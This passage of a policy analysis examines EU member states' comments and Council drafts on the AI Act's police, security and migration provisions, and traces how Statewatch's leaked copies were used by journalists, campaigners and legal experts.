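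Belgium applied its argument about police tools to the whole of point 7. It singled out document checks, where it said AI could outperform human experts and give them "welcome extra help". Neither government commented specifically on polygraphs or on assessing the risks posed by individual migrants, although Belgium's general remark covered both.

Austria and Belgium eventually got the change they wanted on documents, but Austria did not get what it wanted on asylum and visa applications. The papers do not show that the two governments' comments caused the change on documents, and the item was still in France's draft of April 2022, five months after both had objected.

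### National security and the reach of the law

Article 2(3) of the Commission's proposal exempted AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Belgium proposed inserting "or national security", citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. Belgium kept the word "exclusively", which France later put in brackets.

Bulgaria expected "an explicit provision on the exception for public security purposes" and doubted that a recital would be enough. Public security is much broader than national security. The proposal's definition of law enforcement included preventing threats to public security, so an exemption for public security could have removed much everyday policing from the Act. Bulgaria proposed no wording and may have had something narrower in mind. It referred to a treaty provision on public security and to similar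 exceptions in EU law on radio spectrum.

Slovakia raised the same subject without asking for an exemption. It wanted the Council's lawyers to advise whether the EU had the power to regulate public and national security in this way, including private companies' supply of AI to security bodies. It said it wanted to prevent a successful court challenge like those against earlier EU rules on data retention and data flows. The advice could have led to a narrower law, but judging by its other comments, Slovakia was probably not seeking one.

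Slovakia was also the only one of the five to challenge Article 2(4) on fundamental rights grounds. That paragraph exempted foreign authorities and international organisations that used AI under police and judicial cooperation agreements with the EU or its member states. Slovakia warned that this allowed departures from the general rules and noted that the Commission's impact assessment did not cover the consequences. Belgium asked only for a clearer explanation of how the paragraph related to Article 39. Austria did not comment on either exemption, but wanted Article 2 to state that data protection law, including the directive covering police, continued to apply.

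The definition of AI could have affected police more than any of these exemptions. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Portugal objected to the definition in Article 3(1) and the list of techniques in Annex I. Austria thought they would cover almost any modern software, and Portugal called the result "an absurdly vague definition". Bulgaria and Portugal preferred the wording of the Commission's expert group on AI, under which a system had to act with some degree of autonomy.

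Belgium said that, for police, the broad definition might cover search engines and risk assessment techniques that people did not generally regard as AI. A narrower definition would have taken such tools out of the Act altogether, without any mention of policing. Four of the five governments supported narrowing the definition, more than supported any exemption for security. Their reasons were mostly general, and Portugal's included legal certainty and compatibility with international definitions.

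### How far the five papers can be generalised

The five countries, none of them among the EU's largest, had about a tenth of its population in 2021. Governments adopt a law like this one by qualified majority, which takes population into account, so these five could not have passed or blocked the Act by themselves.

Some requests may have had wider support. Bulgaria introduced its objection to the social scoring ban with "like other MS" (member states), but did not name them. The form included an instruction not to alter its layout because this would hinder the "consolidation" of comments, so the Council's staff evidently planned to combine them. Without a combined table, five separate papers can show only that at least one government made a particular demand, not how common the demand was.

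Even a single paper may not represent one settled view. Austria asked for more high-risk categories in its comments on credit scoring and virtual assistants, citing the interests of consumers, but for fewer in its comments on policing and passports, citing the needs of the authorities. Different ministries probably wrote these comments, and the form did not require anyone to reconcile them. Austria's "red line" is therefore good evidence of what its officials demanded in November 2021, but weaker evidence of what its government would have given up to reach a deal.

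## How journalists and campaigners used the documents

Journalists, campaigners and legal experts discussed the Council's drafts in 2022, but it is hard to show that any of them relied on Statewatch's copies. If a publication names or links to Statewatch's copy, that is good evidence that the writer used it. A writer who discusses the same draft without giving a source could have got it from an official, another news site or the Council itself. A campaign demand that merely resembles something in a draft is even weaker evidence.

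None of the outside accounts of the 2021 and 2022 drafts discussed below proves that its writer used Statewatch's copy. They cite the Council's document number, link to a different copy or do not say where the writer read the text. Statewatch's copies may have had more readers than these accounts suggest, because a lawyer who downloads a Council paper from Statewatch will usually cite it as a Council paper.

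### EurActiv's report and Statewatch's full text

In the clearest case, Statewatch relied on the press. After EurActiv revealed France's redraft of the policing provisions in April 2022, Statewatch posted the full 21-page text with a short introduction and quoted EurActiv's account of the main changes at length.

Readers could use the document to check the reporting. EurActiv, for example, had written that France's definition of biometric identification now excluded identity checks such as those used to unlock a smartphone. The paper from the Council of the European Union shows that the definition did leave out systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, or that control access to "a service, a device or premises". Readers could also find points missing from the passages Statewatch quoted. France had put the definition of a "publicly accessible space", which determines where the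 ban on live identification applies, in square brackets for further discussion.

Some other reporters had their own copies. Mangin's *French Presidency of EU Council wants to strengthen role of European Artificial Intelligence Committee* described a French text with the same emergency clause for police and linked to a copy held by his outlet, Agence Europe. Agence Europe's *French Presidency of EU Council clarifies possibilities of use for biometric recognition* covered the consolidated text of June 2022, which Statewatch also posted, but did not say where the reporter had read it. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* drew on minutes of ambassadors' meetings that its journalists had obtained themselves.

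The specialist press still gets such papers directly. In February 2026 Agence Europe saw 226 pages of governments' comments on the amendments to the Act. Two months later the German news service Table.Media published a revised negotiating mandate from the Council of the EU (2026). The Presidency used it to argue against the Parliament's plan to largely remove products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from the high-risk rules, and to offer a five-part compromise. Statewatch's copies were probably most useful to people without a subscription or a contact in a ministry.

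### Campaigners and legal experts

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, discussed the Slovenian and French drafts in *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights* (2022). It criticised Slovenia for exempting AI used exclusively for national security and for taking some police data analysis off the high-risk list. It welcomed Slovenia's extension of the social scoring ban to private bodies, which it had called for. It also described France's emergency clause as a "national security loophole", although the clause concerns public security and applies to the police.

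EDRi quoted that clause in the same words as France's April paper, but could have taken them from an earlier French redraft. France says in the paper's introduction that it had already redrafted Articles 40 to 55a, including the article that contains the clause.

The Meijers Committee, a Dutch group of legal experts, based a legal argument on the exact wording of Slovenia's draft in its *Comments on the AI Regulation Proposal*. The paper cites the draft only as Council document 14278/21, which is not among the main Statewatch papers listed earlier. The draft exempted AI for national security without distinguishing between public and private developers. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but the Court of Justice had ruled that EU law still applied to telecoms companies that keep and pass on data for intelligence services. The committee concluded that the treaties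 did not require the Council to exempt private developers. It also warned that in some countries one organisation handles both policing and national security, and asked the Council to make clear that the Act covered such organisations' police work.

Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, wrote a legal opinion for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) on the same exemption. In its summary, ECNL attributed the exemption to "European legislators", who were also negotiating a separate AI convention at the Council of Europe. The opinion and summary show concern about the exemption, but not that Korff worked from a particular Council paper.

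There is better evidence that campaigners had seen unfinished drafts of some kind. On 17 October 2022 a group of organisations wrote to the Czech minister Ivan Bartoš and other digital ministers about "serious shortcomings" in the Council's position. The letter, Amnesty International's *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), came seven weeks before the Council adopted that position, so the signatories must have worked from drafts or somebody's account of them.

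By 2023 the official mandates of the Council and the Parliament were public, so campaigners no longer needed leaks to know what the Council wanted. Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations* reproduced a joint statement with 115 signatories, coordinated by EDRi. In its *Annex* to the statement, which cited those mandates, EDRi asked negotiators to reject the exemptions for "sensitive operational data" in Articles 53(5) and 54(1)(j), calling the term "vague and broad". Statewatch had raised a similar doubt about the Czech draft a year earlier. Statewatch also signed the statement, so the statement is an example of Statewatch's own campaigning and not of outside use of the papers.

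### Trilogue texts from other publishers

Statewatch does not appear to have published a trilogue text itself. Its 2023 article on police AI mentioned the secret negotiations but carried only the joint statement.

In December 2023, shortly after the political deal, the German news site netzpolitik.org printed the Council's demands in full in Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* ("The member states' wish list"). The document often records the state of the negotiations beside each item, which the earlier Presidency drafts could not do. According to the document, the Council and the Parliament had agreed to remove deep-fake detection from the high-risk list, and the Council also wanted to remove crime analytics and checks on travel documents. Austria and Belgium had objected to the item on travel documents two years earlier, but the document does not show which governments had persuaded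 the Council.

It also shows how much the Council had to concede on live identification. The Council's list contained 19 kinds of offence for which police could use the technology to find suspects. The adopted Act lists 16, leaving out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods.

The political deal still had to be turned into a legal text. On 12 January 2024, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported MEP Svenja Hahn's complaint that, in the resulting text, the Spanish Presidency had departed from the agreement on biometric recognition. The public had no final text to check this against.

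On 22 January Luca Bertuzzi, EurActiv's technology editor, posted an 892-page document. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, it set the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's and the Council's mandates and the draft agreement side by side. Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the Parliament, then shared a 258-page consolidated version. Governments had received the text only the previous afternoon and were to discuss it that Wednesday. Readers could now compare the text with the list on netzpolitik.org, which recorded the Council's demands, though the negotiators had not always agreed to them.

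Evidence of use is much clearer for this text than for Statewatch's drafts. IAPP named both publishers and used the text to work out when different duties would begin. Tech Monitor also named Bertuzzi, and quoted a former German negotiator who called the timetable "incredibly tight". The text attracted more attention than a draft of a few policing articles because it was close to final and companies would soon have to comply with it.

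### *Automating Authority*

Statewatch used Council papers most extensively in *Automating Authority*, an April 2025 report by Chris Jones and Romain Lanneau. It draws on access requests, open data and material from "non-official routes". It argues that the AI Act encourages police, border and criminal justice agencies to develop AI while subjecting them to very little oversight.

Several of its examples go beyond the exemptions for live identification and the public register:

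- Police may use the results of AI systems run by Interpol or foreign authorities under cooperation agreements, even though the Act does not apply to those systems.
- The Act does not protect people outside the EU, including visa applicants whom EU systems will profile.
- Police may test AI on people without their consent if asking for it would prevent the test.

The Act does require foreign partners to provide "adequate safeguards", and tests must not harm the people involved. Jones and Lanneau mention both conditions, but point out that the Act does not explain what adequate safeguards are or who should judge them. They also acknowledge that data protection law still applies and that courts may read some exemptions narrowly. Slovakia had warned about the exemption for foreign authorities in its comments of November 2021, which Statewatch had published, but the report's notes on this point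 do not cite those comments.

To explain how police influenced the Act, the report relies mainly on a later Council paper, 5603/23, a planning document from the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security dated February 2023. The paper credits the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, with having "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". The changes concerned the definition of AI, the high-risk categories, remote biometrics, fingerprinting and the publication of police systems. The Council's position did move in the board's favour on several of these points. But the Hub works closely with the board and could easily have exaggerated the board's success in a planning document. Several governments had also independently asked for similar changes.

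The report could have made more use of the drafts from 2021 and 2022. It says that it is "unclear when or by whom" the term "sensitive operational data" entered the Act, but Statewatch's earlier publications narrow this down. France's paper of April 2022 referred only to the confidentiality of information held by police, while the Czech draft of September 2022 used the new term. The term therefore entered the text between those dates, when first France and then Czechia was drafting it.

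Legal and policy publications took up the report within weeks, and in this case they named Statewatch as their source. Some also repeated a mistake from Statewatch's press release, *EU's secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, which announced "a total exemption from the Act, until at least 2031" for high-risk systems used by public authorities. In fact, the delay covers only existing systems and ends in 2030, and the Act's bans apply in the meantime. The full report gives the correct dates.

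*Secretive Security AI Agenda Sparks Concern Over Civil Liberties* (Pingen, 2025), published in the criminal law journal eucrim, repeated the 2031 claim. Digital Watch's *EU criticised for secretive security AI plans* limited the claim to "certain high-risk systems". A second eucrim article, *Statewatch: The EU Security AI Complex Must Be Questioned* (Wahl, 2025), summarised the report's structure and conclusions but did not include the claim.

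### Influence on the law

No government or official is on record as having changed a clause of the Council's position because of the publicity, though it may have prevented something worse. Any effect should be visible before December 2022, while the drafts were still secret and open to change. Statewatch had published most of its papers by June of that year, and campaigners protested in October. But according to CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, the position that ministers adopted in December still created exemptions for police and migration authorities and weakened the ban on live identification.

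Campaigners had more success once the Parliament was involved. EDRi asked in its annex for bans on all three practices in this table. The table draws on Henning's account of the negotiations.

| Practice | Parliament's demand | Council's demand | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching recorded footage for a person | Require a court's permission | Treat as high-risk and notify authorities | High-risk, with authorisation when police search for a particular suspect or convict |
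| Emotion recognition | Ban most uses | Ban only at work and in education | Ban only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Ban unless the person consents | Allow if the trait is directly linked to a specific crime or threat | Ban, with a disputed exception for police |

The Parliament won most of what it wanted on inferring sensitive traits, the two sides compromised on recorded footage, and the Council prevailed on emotion recognition. The Parliament also had the Council's official mandate, so it could oppose that mandate without Statewatch's copies.

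The adopted Act matches one of the annex's narrower requests by dropping the exemption for "sensitive operational data" from the annual reports on regulatory sandboxes. Campaigners may have contributed to this change, but negotiators could equally have made it while redrafting the article for other reasons.

A week before the December 2023 trilogue, EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023) asked the Council to meet campaigners' larger demands: a full ban on remote biometric identification in public, no arbitrary exemptions for security and migration authorities, and full public accountability for high-risk AI. The Act met none of these in full. In March 2024, a coalition that included Statewatch concluded in EDRi's *A dangerous precedent* that the Act had created "a parallel legal framework" for police, migration and security authorities. The coalition blamed pressure from governments, police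 and the security industry.

National security was probably the hardest point for campaigners to win. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that governments had already sought an almost identical exemption in 2021, in a proposed regulation on electronic communications. They had therefore held this position since before most drafts of the AI Act existed. Computer Weekly reported that ECNL still listed the exemption among the Act's main flaws in its evaluation of the final law.

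### Selection and framing

Statewatch campaigns on the subjects its documents cover, which gives critics a reason to distrust how it selects and presents them. Statewatch is open about its position. In *Automating Authority*, Jones and Lanneau write that some people will see the spread of police AI as positive and others as negative, and place themselves in "the latter camp".

Statewatch presented the Council papers in different ways. In its article on France's April draft, it wrote of "mass biometric surveillance" and of plans to "loosen" restrictions. But it introduced the consolidated text of June 2022 with a neutral description of the law and the latest changes, and Portugal's final discussion paper with little more than the meeting details and an extract.

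Readers can check a misleading summary against the full text. The text of France's draft, for example, shows that it did not remove police systems from the public register. But checking takes effort. France's explanatory note is in French and its annex is in English. The 2031 claim spread even though the correct dates were in the report that the writers were describing.

Access to the full text does less to protect against biased selection, because readers cannot see what was left out. The five governments' comments, at least, do not look hand-picked to embarrass the Council, because they include Slovakia's call for a temporary ban on live identification by police, which complicates the account of governments weakening the law.
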